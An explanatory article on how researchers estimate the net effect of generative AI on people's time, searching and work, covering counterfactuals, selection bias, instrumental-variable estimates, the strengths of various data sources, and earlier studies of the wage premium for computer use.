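# Measuring what AI changes in daily behaviour, beyond how much it is used

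## Gross use and net effect

Generative AI tools produce text, images or computer code in reply to requests in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Since then, economists and other social scientists have tried to measure how such tools change people's ordinary weeks, including how often they search the web, which sites they visit, how long they work and how much free time they have. The researchers want to compare what people do when they have the tools with what the same people would do without them.

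Most published figures measure gross use. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 24% of all US adults do so. EMARKETER's *Adults Will Spend 16 Minutes per Day With GenAI in 2026* forecasts an average across all adults, including those who don't use it. In November 2026 Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, told the newsletter Big Technology that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a summary of the interview in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026).

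These figures all measure *gross usage*, meaning the people, time, sessions or messages that go to an AI tool. The *net effect* is the difference between what people do with AI available and what the same people would have done without it. Researchers never observe what people would have done without AI (the *counterfactual*), so they have to estimate it.

Gross use and net effect can differ widely. In a hypothetical example, a woman spends 60 minutes a week with a chatbot. Without it, she would have spent 25 of those minutes on a search engine, 20 on other websites, 5 minutes messaging colleagues for help and 10 watching television.

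| What the 60 chatbot minutes replaced | Minutes | Change in her time online |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 25 | 0 |
| Other websites | 20 | 0 |
| Messaging colleagues | 5 | 0 |
| Television (new time online) | 10 | +10 |
| Total | 60 | +10 |

Her gross usage is 60 minutes, but her time online rises by only 10. The other 50 minutes are *displacement*, activity that shrinks because AI takes its place. The net effect also depends on the outcome. It is −25 minutes for search, −10 for television, and zero for the total length of her week, which is always 10,080 minutes. If she had asked her colleagues aloud instead of by message, her time online would have risen by 15 minutes, because the 5 minutes of asking that AI replaced would have been offline. The net effect equals the full 60 minutes only for time on the chatbot itself, which gross usage already measures.

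Displacement on this scale does occur. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) tracks households' browsing before and after they take up AI. By weeks 20 to 30, their conventional searches had fallen by about 39%, or roughly 14 a week from an earlier level of around 35.

Some usage figures include a guess about what people would have done without AI. Fry also said that ChatGPT's "search-like" queries had reached about 20% of Google's volume. According to ClawBeat, OpenAI counts as search-like any request that would traditionally have gone to a search engine. But not every such request replaces a Google search. A follow-up question takes almost no effort inside a chat, and some people who ask one would never have opened a new tab for it. EMARKETER's minutes have a different problem, because the firm counts an hour on the phone in front of the television as an hour of each. Chatbot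 time can therefore grow in its tables without time on anything else shrinking.

### Replaced, faster or new

Suppose the same woman has three chatbot sessions of ten minutes each. In one she compares washing machines, which would otherwise have taken her ten minutes on a search engine. In another she drafts a letter of complaint that would have taken 40 minutes by hand. In the last she writes a comic poem for a neighbour's birthday, which she would never have attempted. The chatbot's log contains 30 minutes of use. The net effect on the time she spends on these tasks is 0 minutes for the washing machines, −30 for the letter and +10 for the poem, or 20 minutes less in all.

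Replacing an old tool, doing the same task faster and doing something new therefore all look the same in a usage total. Doing something new causes the most trouble, because it distorts people's own accounts of what AI saves them. The AI evaluation group METR (2026) gives an example in a note on task substitution. An engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests (packaged changes to a program's code). Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still splits the day evenly, so daily output goes from four documents and four pull requests to four documents and eight pull requests.

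AI's gain is 33% measured on the old day's work, which took eight hours and would now take six, and 50% measured on the new day's work, which takes eight hours and would once have taken twelve. The gain in what the engineer achieves differs somewhat from both. If the value of a day is the square root of documents times pull requests, one of METR's illustrations, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. If each pull request takes one hour instead of five, the three gains are further apart, at 67%, 200% and 124% respectively.

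*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the general model, in which a person divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value always lies between the gain on old tasks and the gain on new ones. This ordering can break down when people misjudge where AI helps them, as METR concedes. The model still explains how someone can truthfully say "this would have taken me twelve hours" and mislead, since without AI they would not have spent the twelve hours. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the time it would once have taken.

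Survey answers fit this account. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but questions about the value of the work gave lower medians, between 1.4 and 2 times. Both results are self-reports from a convenience sample, and participants in METR's early-2025 experiment overestimated AI's effect on their task times by an average of 40 percentage points. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that, among users of its Claude chatbot who mentioned productivity, 48% described doing new kinds of things and 40% described speed. The respondents were volunteers with personal accounts, and Claude sorted their free-text answers, so the results are weak evidence for the exact split, but they do suggest that new activity is too common to ignore.

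The time people spend on a task can also stay the same while their output changes. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) estimate that households that adopt ChatGPT spend as much time as before on productive tasks online, including time using the chatbot, and more time on leisure browsing. The study covers browsing on home computers and does not measure what the households got done. Its estimate of the efficiency gain therefore depends on the accuracy of a model of how households divide their time.

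### Two outcomes, one of them visible

Statisticians define the net effect using two *potential outcomes* for each person. Let Y be the outcome of interest, say weekly minutes online. Y(1) is the value of Y if the person uses the chatbot, and Y(0) is the value if the same person does not use it in the same week. The net effect for that person is Y(1) − Y(0). In the ledger, Y(1) might be 610 and Y(0) 600, a net effect of 10 minutes. The 60 minutes of chatbot use are part of Y(1), and by themselves they give no information about Y(0).

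A person either uses the chatbot that week or does not, so only one of the two numbers can ever be observed. Holland (1986) named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. In Holland's examples, someone who flicks a light switch on and off seems to see both outcomes, because nobody doubts that the room otherwise stays the same, but a ten-year-old who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also have spent that year on the old one.

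Chatbot use is much more like the arithmetic course. A researcher can treat last month's behaviour as this month's Y(0), but only by assuming that nothing else in the person's life has changed. The alternative is to estimate an average effect instead of an individual one, by comparing the average of Y(1) in some people with the average of Y(0) in others. As Holland stressed, the validity of that comparison depends on how people end up in each group.

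### Without which AI?

Y(0) also needs a more precise definition than "without AI" because, as Holland wrote, "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". "Without AI" could mean without this chatbot, without any chatbot, or in a world where nobody ever released generative AI. The ledger can include invented numbers for each case, with 610 minutes online in the observed week.

| Comparison world | Minutes online there | Net effect |
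|---|---|---|
| This chatbot is gone, its rivals remain | 608 | +2 |
| All chatbots are gone, the rest of the web is as it is today | 600 | +10 |
| Nobody ever released generative AI | 615 | −5 |

If only her usual chatbot disappears, the woman moves to a competitor and little changes. If all chatbots disappear, she goes back to searching, but Google now places an AI-written summary, the AI Overview, above many of its results. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) distinguishes chatbots, which are a separate destination, from AI search, which appears inside searches that people already make and requires no decision to adopt it. So a person without a chatbot still uses AI. With no generative AI at all, she has to open more pages to find her answers and spends more time online than she does now, which reverses the sign of the effect.

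Other people also behave differently in a world where one person gives up AI than in a world where AI never existed. Blank and colleagues cite several studies in which activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell after ChatGPT's release. A programmer who gives up chatbots today therefore returns to a quieter forum than if ChatGPT had never appeared. Habit also matters. One developer told METR (2026) that working the old way felt like crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. After a year of AI, that developer's outcome without it, Y(0), probably differs from that of someone who never started. Taking a tool away for a few weeks is useful for measuring the short-run loss to people with settled habits, but it cannot show what would have happened if the tool had never existed.

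### Why users differ from non-users

The obvious stand-in for a user's Y(0) is the behaviour of people who do not use AI. It fails because people choose whether to use it. Suppose users average 700 minutes online a week and non-users 600. The gap of 100 has two parts:

(users' average with AI − users' average without AI) + (users' average without AI − non-users' average without AI)

If AI users spend 700 minutes online and non-users spend 600, but the users would have spent 690 without AI, then AI accounts for only 10 minutes of the 100-minute gap. This average effect among people who use the tool is called the *average effect of treatment on the treated*, or ATT. The other 90 minutes are selection bias, which arises because the two groups would differ even without AI. Collecting more data on the same two groups will not reduce it.

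People who use AI differ from people who don't. Imas's *Who Uses AI (and How)?* reviews the evidence on adoption, including Danish records that cover 18,000 workers. In those records, people who took up ChatGPT had earned more before it existed than those who didn't, and women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to use it for work.

Timing is harder to control for than fixed traits like income. People often start using a chatbot when their needs change, such as when they begin a new job, enrol on a course or start looking for work. A man who loses his job in March may open ChatGPT in April to rewrite his CV, and his visits to job boards and use of email jump in the same month. Comparing his April with his February would attribute the whole job hunt to the chatbot. Blank and colleagues raise this concern, that adoption may follow life events and the tasks a household happens to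 face. Following the same people over time removes the effect of their constant traits but doesn't solve this problem, so such studies must assume *parallel trends*, meaning that users and the comparison group would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

### Offers, users and compliers

Offering a tool at random can break the link between need and use. Suppose a tool is available only by invitation, and a lottery invites 100 out of 200 people. Of those invited, 80 use the tool. Later, the 100 people invited average 608 minutes online a week, and the other 100 average 600.

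The difference of 8 minutes is the *intention-to-treat effect* (ITT), the mean effect of being offered access, whether or not a person takes it up. The comparison is fair because lottery winners and losers differ only by luck. But the ITT understates the effect on people who use the tool, because the 20 people who ignored the offer behaved as they would have anyway and pulled the average towards zero. The whole effect must therefore come from the other 80, so the mean effect per user is 8 / 0.8 = 10 minutes.

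Bloom's *Accounting for No-Shows in Experimental Evaluation Designs* (1984) worked out estimators for this situation, and evaluators now call the division the Bloom correction. Peck, Litwok and Keele (2017) point out that it usually treats the no-show rate as known, although that rate is an estimate with sampling error. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* warns against comparing the 80 users with the 120 people who did not use the tool, because the 20 who declined are unlikely to be a random subset and the comparison lets self-selection back in.

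The division is valid only if the offer affects the outcome solely through use of the tool. An invitation that came with a talk on managing time online would break that condition, because the talk might change the habits of people who never opened the tool. A random offer that meets the condition is an example of an *instrument*, something that changes AI use and affects the outcome only through that change.

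Most chatbots are open to anyone, which complicates the calculation. Suppose 80 in 100 people with an offer use the tool, and so do 40 in 100 people without one. The offer has changed the behaviour of only 40 in 100. If the ITT is now 4 minutes, dividing by 0.4 again gives 10 minutes, but this is the average effect for a narrower group, the *compliers*, who use the tool if they get an offer and not otherwise. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved that the calculation gives this average, the LATE, provided that the offer puts nobody off using the tool. They also treated the invitation-only case, where nobody can take part without an offer and the same calculation gives the ATT.

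The experiment does not show how the chatbot affects the 40 in every 100 people who would use it regardless. Nobody observes them without it, so, as *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains, the average effect on them cannot be identified without further assumptions. They may well be the keenest users and the people whose weeks AI has changed most.

*Instrumental Variables* (2014) quotes the economist Angus Deaton, "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE", and a similar complaint from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It answers that instrumental variables are used in second-best settings, where compliers are the only group whose average effect the data can credibly estimate. How much the objection matters depends on the decision. A company considering buying licences wants the ITT, since it pays for every licence, including the idle ones, which are common. Imas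 cites a study of 500 firms in which only about half of the engineers had begun using AI coding tools 18 months after their firm bought them. Someone asking how AI has affected its existing users wants the ATT, and a LATE estimated from hesitant latecomers could be far from it.

Random assignment does not remove self-selection either, because people still decide whether to take part. In an experiment that began in August 2025, METR asked software developers to submit tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. A growing share of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Randomisation worked as intended on the submitted tasks, but the missing ones were probably those where AI helps most, and METR concluded that its estimate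 of the speed-up was likely too low.

Researchers estimate the missing Y(0) in several other ways. The crudest is to use the behaviour of non-users without adjustment. Staggered difference-in-differences uses the change over the same months among people who have not yet adopted the tool or never do. Exposure instruments compare people whose earlier habits made a chatbot very useful with otherwise similar people whose habits did not. Studies of launches and bans use behaviour just before the launch or ban, or in places it did not reach. A synthetic control is a weighted mix of unaffected countries, websites or other units, with weights chosen so that the mix matches the affected unit's past. Experiments that randomise access or removal use the people randomly assigned to the other group.

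## What logs, surveys, diaries and browsing records can show

Every way of estimating Y(0) starts from data on what people did, and each kind of data covers a different part of their week. For the woman who spent 60 minutes with a chatbot, a chat log would record those minutes, her browsing records would show the drop in searches, and a time diary would show that she watched less television, but no single source would have all three.

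### Chat logs

Companies that run chatbots have records of the conversations. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues ran an automated classifier over a representative sample of messages. They also found that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of the total.

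OpenAI now updates these figures regularly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 and sorts them by topic and by whether the user wants information, wants a job done or is only expressing something. It covers only accounts that individuals manage, not company accounts, and excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work share of messages on consumer accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. That share would fall if employees switched from personal accounts to company ones, even if they were using ChatGPT more at work than before.

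For the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a similar series, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations hour by hour and found that use closely follows the ordinary week. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and on the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. People cooked dinner and filed taxes before chatbots existed, so much of this use probably replaces something else. The logs don't show what it replaces, because they don't record people's use of cookbooks, search engines or accountants.

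Nor do shares of chats translate into shares of people's time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) gives an example: data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions but an estimated 27.6% of their time. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, set out the general problem. A task's share of all chats is

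(how common the task is × share of workers who use AI for it × chats per instance of the task) / total chats

Suppose two tasks are equally common. Sixty per cent of workers use AI for the first and need one message each time, while 20% use it for the second and need nine. The second task then accounts for 75% of the messages (180 of every 240), although a third as many workers use AI for it.

Classifiers also introduce errors, because they work from the text of a chat and usually lack the user's occupation. If an economics professor asks for help with data, O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, would count that as research in the professor's field. A classifier may well label it data analysis, which O*NET does not list for economics professors. Classifiers put more than 15% of ChatGPT messages under "edit written materials or documents", an activity listed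 for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. Across 332 work activities, Bick and colleagues found that the task shares in their survey had a correlation of 0.11 with ChatGPT's, 0.34 with Claude's and 0.10 with Microsoft Copilot's. Correlations between the three companies' logs were similarly low, from 0.08 to 0.38. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in dates and definitions, as the Claude data were from March 2025 and OpenAI counts single messages while the others count whole conversations.

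A company can learn more than its logs show by linking them to a questionnaire, as Anthropic did for about 9,700 users. Of these, 86% reported gains in speed and 27% reported saving on services they would otherwise have had to buy, which at least concerns displacement. But the sample excludes anyone with fewer than five sessions, so it misses people who tried Claude and found little use for it. About 30% of respondents also work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

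Few outsiders can check any of this. Most must rely on what the companies publish, or on public datasets that lean towards casual use. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes an exception, a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies and Anthropic collected the data for them.

### Surveys of adoption

Surveys, unlike chat logs, include people who don't use AI. Bick and colleagues use the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64 online each quarter and has covered generative AI since August 2024. The respondents come from a commercial panel of about 15 million members that isn't a random sample of the country, so the researchers recruit to demographic quotas, copy the wording of the government's monthly labour-force survey, and weight the answers to match that survey. In May 2026,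 62% of respondents used generative AI, 55% used it outside work, and 45% of workers used it for their jobs. Among people who use it for work, average weekly hours of use have been flat since late 2024, so the growth in work use has come from new users.

In the survey's task module, respondents see the ten most important tasks in their occupation, pick the ones they do, and mark those they regularly use AI for. The task alone explains about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding the worker's education, race, sex and age raises that only to 13%, and giving each worker a separate constant raises it to 44%. So some people use AI for nearly everything they do while others in the same job hardly use it, and the usual demographic questions barely predict who does. A study that matches users to non-users on age, sex and education therefore leaves most of the selection problem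 unsolved.

The measured rate of AI use depends heavily on wording. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) puts AI use at work at 55% in March 2026, ten points above the figure from Bick and colleagues two months later. The Census definition of AI includes voice recognition and machine learning, and 30% of the people it counts as users had not used AI in the previous week, which leaves about 38% of workers who had. Suh and Oh's *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that, in a 2025 survey of Korean workers, 63.5% had ever used generative AI, 51.8% had ever used it for work, and 37.4% had used it for work in the past week. Changes in wording can also break a trend. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Census Bureau widened the AI question in its business survey from "producing goods or services" to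 any business function, so a jump at that date may not reflect a change in what firms do.

These definitions affect estimates of the net effect, because researchers divide the ITT by the rise in use. In the earlier example of a chatbot open to anyone, an ITT of 4 minutes and a 40-point rise in use gave 10 minutes per complier. If those 40 points counted everyone who had ever tried the tool, and use in the past week rose by only 25 points, dividing by the weekly figure would give 16 minutes per complier. Surveys like these can measure the rise in use, but not the 4 minutes unless they also include questions about how people spent their time.

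### Asking users what AI saved them

An easy way to estimate Y(0), the outcome without AI, is to ask people. The Census Bureau asked workers who had used AI in the previous week how many more hours their work would have taken without it. A quarter answered less than one hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four hours, and 15% more than four. Ten per cent said they had saved no time, and 3% said they had lost time. The median answer is one to two hours, or 2.5% to 5% of a 40-hour week.

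Suh and Oh of the Bank of Korea also asked about output in their survey of 5,512 workers in May and June 2025. To limit recall errors, they asked about individual tasks rather than for a single total. Respondents chose their main tasks from a list, reported how AI had changed the weekly hours each one took, and estimated their current output on each against a pre-AI level of 100. Among people who had used AI for work in the previous week, working time had fallen by 3.8%. The abstract gives this figure alongside the 51.8% adoption rate, but it applies only to the 37.4% of workers who were recent users. Across all workers, the reduction is 1.4%. About half of the users reported savings near zero. The paper also gives 2.8% as the saving among professionals, the highest for any occupation. That can't be right if the average for all users is 3.8%, so the two figures probably have different bases.

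Time saved had almost no correlation with change in output (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the saved time mainly as leisure on the job. As evidence, they estimate that leisure's share of users' time at work rose by 1.3 percentage points, and that people who saved more time were more satisfied, even when their output was unchanged.

The low correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Suppose AI speeds up two workers equally. One finishes early and reports time saved, with output still at 100. The other works the same hours and reports no time saved, with output of 110. Neither reports both gains, so the correlation would probably be low even if half the workforce were producing more. Errors in both answers push it further towards zero. The correlation also doesn't measure average output, which could have risen for everyone. The direct estimate of leisure is better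 evidence, though it may cover only part of the gain. If four-fifths of paid time is active work, a 3.8% cut in active work frees about 3% of the working day, and the 1.3 points of leisure account for less than half of that. The rest could have gone into shorter days or tasks that respondents did not list.

All such answers share a few biases.

*Recall.* Respondents must remember how long a task took before they had AI, which for many of them was years ago. Those who have never done the task without AI have to imagine how long it would take. The question may also lead respondents to count "Cadillac tasks" at the time they would have taken without AI, which inflates the saving.

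*Social desirability.* People adjust their answers to look good, and the direction of the bias depends on the workplace. Someone whose employer has just bought AI licences for everybody may exaggerate the effect of AI, while someone who spends the saved hour reading the news has a reason not to report it. Anonymity helps, but many people are still reluctant to admit to being idle. This bias probably affects estimates of leisure on the job most.

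*Forgotten checking time.* People easily remember a draft that appeared in ten seconds, but they may record the half-hour they later spent correcting its figures as "editing" or "email", or a colleague may do the correcting. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. Most presumably don't read it all, but the time they do spend reading should be counted.

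These biases probably push reported savings upwards, as they did for the software developers in METR's early-2025 experiment, who overestimated AI's effect on their speed. The similarity between the American and Korean figures is weak evidence that they are accurate, because people who answer similar questions tend to make similar mistakes. The answers are more useful for ranking tasks than for measuring hours. Suh and Oh's respondents reported the largest savings on problem-solving and data analysis (11.8%), and reported that physical coordination and customer complaints took longer with AI. That ranking would hold even if respondents were somewhat too optimistic about AI across all tasks.

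### Time diaries

Time diaries avoid the hypothetical question because respondents report only what they did yesterday. The main American example is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). In 2025 interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people aged 15 and over, and each went through one day in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., stating how long every activity lasted. The entries must add up to 24 hours, so more time on one activity means less on another. Diaries are therefore well suited to measuring total working time and leisure, and the survey's data go back to 2003, long before chatbots.

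Time diaries such as the American Time Use Survey record AI use badly, for two reasons. First, interviewers record one main activity at a time, and collect simultaneous activities only for childcare. If someone questions a chatbot on their phone during a film, the diary records only watching television, whereas EMARKETER would count the hour twice, once for each activity. Second, the activity codes describe purposes rather than tools. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Activity Lexicon* lists "creating shopping lists on Alexa" as an example of household organisation and planning, alongside lists on paper. A dinner menu from ChatGPT would presumably be coded the same way.

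Coding activities by purpose helps measure outcomes, because it shows whether people spend less time on planning, whatever method they use. But the survey doesn't record who used AI. In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) opened a comment period on adding AI questions to it. According to the Bureau's notice, reproduced in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026), no federal survey currently links people's use of AI to a detailed record of their activities. The new questions would cover whether people have used AI tools and for which tasks, and would run for two years from January 2027. The Bureau was still seeking clearance from the White House budget office when FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) appeared in July. Since the 2025 results came out in June 2026, results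 for 2027 would probably arrive in mid-2028.

For its ATLAS project, Google sampled 15 million logged interactions with its AI products and matched the personal requests among them to the time-use survey's activity categories. This shows how the requests were divided among activities, but not how much of anyone's day they took up or freed.

Even with AI questions, the diaries can't show how a person's time changes after adopting AI, because each person contributes only a single day. Researchers can only compare users with non-users, who may differ in other ways. The sample is also small for the effects in question. If daily leisure varies between people with a standard deviation of four hours, and the sample splits into 3,000 users and 3,000 non-users, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 12 minutes a day either way. The median saving in the Census survey, one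 to two hours a week, is 9 to 17 minutes a day. A year of diaries could easily miss a difference of that size, and a second year would help only somewhat.

### Workplace telemetry

Employers' systems record code submitted, calls made, contracts processed and hours of AI use as they happen. Wilmers and colleagues studied such records inside Anthropic. By August 2026, AI agents were working six hours interactively for every hour employees worked. Code per person, sales per representative and contracts processed all rose. The researchers also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

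The output figures come from company systems and don't depend on anyone's memory. But this is still a before-and-after comparison, and employees may start using a tool just when a big project arrives. Output here means whatever the software counts, and twice as much code need not be worth twice as much, as in METR's example of the engineer with eight pull requests. Agent hours measure gross usage, so an agent that runs all night adds eight hours to the total without changing how anyone spent the night. Anthropic is also very unlike a typical employer, because it builds the tools and has reorganised its work around them.

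Researchers can use telemetry to estimate a tool's net effect on output and on time spent in work software if some staff get the tool before others for reasons unrelated to their workload. Telemetry covers only activity in the company's systems, so an employee who finishes at four and logs off at five looks much the same in the data as one who works until five.

### Clickstream panels

A clickstream panel records the address of each web page its members open and when they open it. Blank, Schubert and Zhang's household study uses such data. Researchers can date a household's first visit to a chatbot, look back over months of earlier browsing, and see how visits to search engines, forums and shops change afterwards. Of the sources here, only clickstream panels routinely cover both the chatbot and its online substitutes for the same people, before and after they start using it.

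Most panels cover home computers, so they miss phones, offline life and usually the office. If a woman stops looking up recipes on her laptop and asks the ChatGPT app on her phone instead, the panel records fewer searches and no chatbot use, and a researcher would count her as a non-user. If another household moves its searches to a phone for reasons unrelated to AI and tries a chatbot the same month, the chatbot will appear to have replaced the searches. Panels also usually leave out prompts, so an hour on a chatbot site may be coursework, a love letter or an open tab that nobody is looking at. Panels can support estimates of the net effect on browsing on the recorded device, but estimating the effect on leisure or a person's whole day requires further assumptions.

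### AI inside older tools

People who don't use AI are getting hard to find, which makes it difficult to compare users with non-users. Bick and colleagues treat their figure of 62% as a lower bound because their survey counts only the AI that respondents notice, and someone who accepts an automatic writing suggestion may not think of it as generative AI. Surveys will often class people who see AI Overviews as non-users too, and a browsing panel will record only an ordinary search.

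People who use no chatbot but see AI Overviews in search are already partly exposed to generative AI, so comparing them with chatbot users measures only the effect of a chatbot in a world where search already contains AI. Suppose two people would each open 40 web pages a week if generative AI had never existed. One uses no chatbot, but AI Overviews cut her total to 34. The other uses a chatbot and opens 25. The gap between them is 9 pages, but the full effect of generative AI is 15 pages for the chatbot user and 6 for the non-user. Reporting the 9-page gap as the effect of AI would therefore leave out 6 pages for each of them. If Google adds Overviews partway through a study, the trend in non-users' browsing will also change at that point. It may change more than the trend for chatbot users, because people who have moved their questions to a chatbot see fewer Overviews.

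Some people in the comparison group may use the tool under study on a phone or work account that the data don't cover. If a chatbot adds 10 minutes a week to time online and 30% of the supposed non-users use it, their average rises by 3 minutes and the estimated effect shrinks to 7 minutes. Researchers can correct for this if they know the share of supposed non-users who use the tool, which is a good reason to survey panel members about their other devices.

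| Source | What it records | What it misses | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Topics, timing and amount of use on one company's tool | Everything outside the chat; often company accounts | Gross usage |
| Adoption surveys | Who uses AI, and for which tasks | AI that people don't notice | Rates of use, needed for effects per user |
| Self-reported savings | Users' own guess at time without AI | Checking time; work they would not have done | Rankings of tasks; a rough size for the time effect |
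| Time diaries | Main activities over one whole day | Most AI use; the same person on other days | Effects on work and leisure, by group |
| Workplace telemetry | Output and software use at one employer | Life outside work; idle time; work with no digital trace | Effects on counted output |
| Clickstream panels | Web visits on one device over time | Phones, offline life, prompts | Effects on browsing, including displaced searches |

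## How the effects of office computers were measured

Economists spent more than twenty years trying to measure what office computers did to pay and productivity. They compared workers who used computers with workers who didn't, national output before and after computers spread, and firms that bought many computers with firms that bought few. Each comparison used a different stand-in for Y(0), the outcome without the technology, and the flaws economists found in them also affect studies of AI.

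### Computer users and everyone else

In October 1984 and October 1989, interviewers for the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of the labour force, asked people whether they had direct, hands-on use of a computer at work. The share who did rose from 24.6% to 37.4%. Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, used the answers to estimate how much more computer users earned than otherwise similar workers. His basic method was a regression of the form

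ln W = βX + αC + ε

Here W is a worker's hourly wage, X is a list of traits such as education and experience, C is 1 for computer users and 0 for everyone else, and ε is everything else that affects pay. The coefficient α is roughly the percentage wage premium for using a computer. Krueger estimated it at 10 to 15%, but the estimate depends heavily on which traits X includes, as the 1989 results in the 1991 working-paper version show.

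| What the comparison holds constant | Computer premium |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% |
| Education, experience, sex, race, union membership and similar traits | 20.6% |
| The same traits and broad occupation | 17.6% |
| The same traits and narrower occupation | 13.9% |
| The same traits, narrower occupation and industry | 11.4% |

If learning to use a computer gets someone into a better-paid occupation, controlling for occupation removes part of the effect from the estimate. But the fall in the premium from the first row to the second worried Krueger, because it suggested that other traits the survey didn't record might explain some of the remaining premium.

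Krueger checked in several ways whether computer users earned more only because they were more able. If so, people who used a computer only at home should have earned about as much extra as those who used one only at work. But the home users earned 7% more than people with no computer, and the work users 17.7% more. Among secretaries, the largest narrow occupation in the survey, computer users earned 6% more in 1984 and 9% more in 1989. In a separate sample of young workers with only a high-school education, controlling for test scores and school grades barely changed the premium. Krueger also reasoned that companies would probably give computers to their best workers first, so the premium should have fallen as computers spread to more ordinary workers. Instead, it rose slightly between 1984 and 1989.

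As a check, Krueger compared people born in different years, since computer use had grown faster in some age groups than in others, and estimated a wage premium of about 29%. That estimate failed a statistical test of its assumptions, and it rose by more than half when he changed how he controlled for age.

Krueger also looked at what people used their computers for. Email had the highest wage premium, which he attributed to senior executives using it often. If so, the premium doesn't show that using email raised anyone's pay, and the same doubt applies to the computer premium as a whole.

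### The pencil test

DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The returns to computer use revisited*, raised the same doubt by looking at more ordinary tools. They used three large German surveys from between 1979 and 1992, in which workers listed the equipment they used on the job. The wage premium for using a computer was very similar to the American one, but large premiums were also associated with using calculators, telephones, and pens or pencils, and with sitting down at work.

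Almost anyone can use a pencil, so employers have no reason to pay extra for the skill. The pencil premium must come from something else about the people who have pencils at work, such as abilities or responsibilities that the survey didn't record. Many computer users had the same kind of desk job, so these unrecorded differences could also have produced the computer premium. The pencil comparison is a placebo test, in which researchers apply a method to something that cannot have the effect they are studying. If they find an effect anyway, the method is unreliable.

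The test does not prove that computers had no effect on pay. Suppose unrecorded traits add 12% to desk workers' pay and computer skills add another 5%. The regression would then show a 12% premium for pencils and a 17% premium for computers. A researcher could not find the effect of computers by subtracting one from the other, because the people with computers may differ from the people with pencils. As far as the researcher could tell, the true effect could be 5%, zero, or more than 5%.

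Computers could also have changed pay without any premium for the people who used them. A manager whose secretary has a word processor may get more done and earn more without using a computer. Krueger's estimates left out such spillovers. In *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, Spitz-Oener (2007) cites a related argument that computers can raise the value of other skills, and so change who earns what, even if employers don't pay for computer use itself.

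Spitz-Oener also repeated the pencil test on the 1998/99 wave of the same German survey, which covered more than 30,000 people. The pencil premium had disappeared and telephone users now earned less than others, but the computer premium was still around 15% when all the tools were included in one regression. She speculates that computer users' jobs had moved towards analysis and dealing with people, and that employers pay for those tasks.

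That result restores a little credibility to the computer premium. Sitting down at work still carried a premium in 1998/99, so the method still failed one of its placebo tests. The pencil may also have become a worse placebo. If desk workers had moved to keyboards by then, pencil use would no longer have identified them, and a pencil premium of zero would be weak evidence that the computer premium was free of selection.

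### The same workers before and after

Comparing workers' pay with their own earlier pay deals more directly with ability that the data don't record. Entorf and Kramarz did this in *Does Unmeasured Ability Explain the Higher Wages of New Technology Workers* (1997), using French data that matched workers to their firms. They found that more able workers got the new technology, and that each year of experience with it then added about 1% to their pay.

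Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz (1999), in *New Technologies, Wages, and Worker Selection*, reported that French computer users earned 15 to 20% more than non-users, much as in the United States. But these workers had already earned more before they got computers, and computer use raised their wages by only 2% in total. About nine-tenths of the French premium therefore reflected which workers got computers.

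Such estimates are sensitive to mistakes in the data because they depend on the few people who start or stop using a computer. Suppose 5 workers in 100 start in a given year, and 5 more appear to start because they ticked the wrong box in one of the two years. Half of the apparent starters did not change, so the estimated effect is half its true size. In their 1997 working paper, Entorf and colleagues allowed for such errors and put the total return at no more than 4%.

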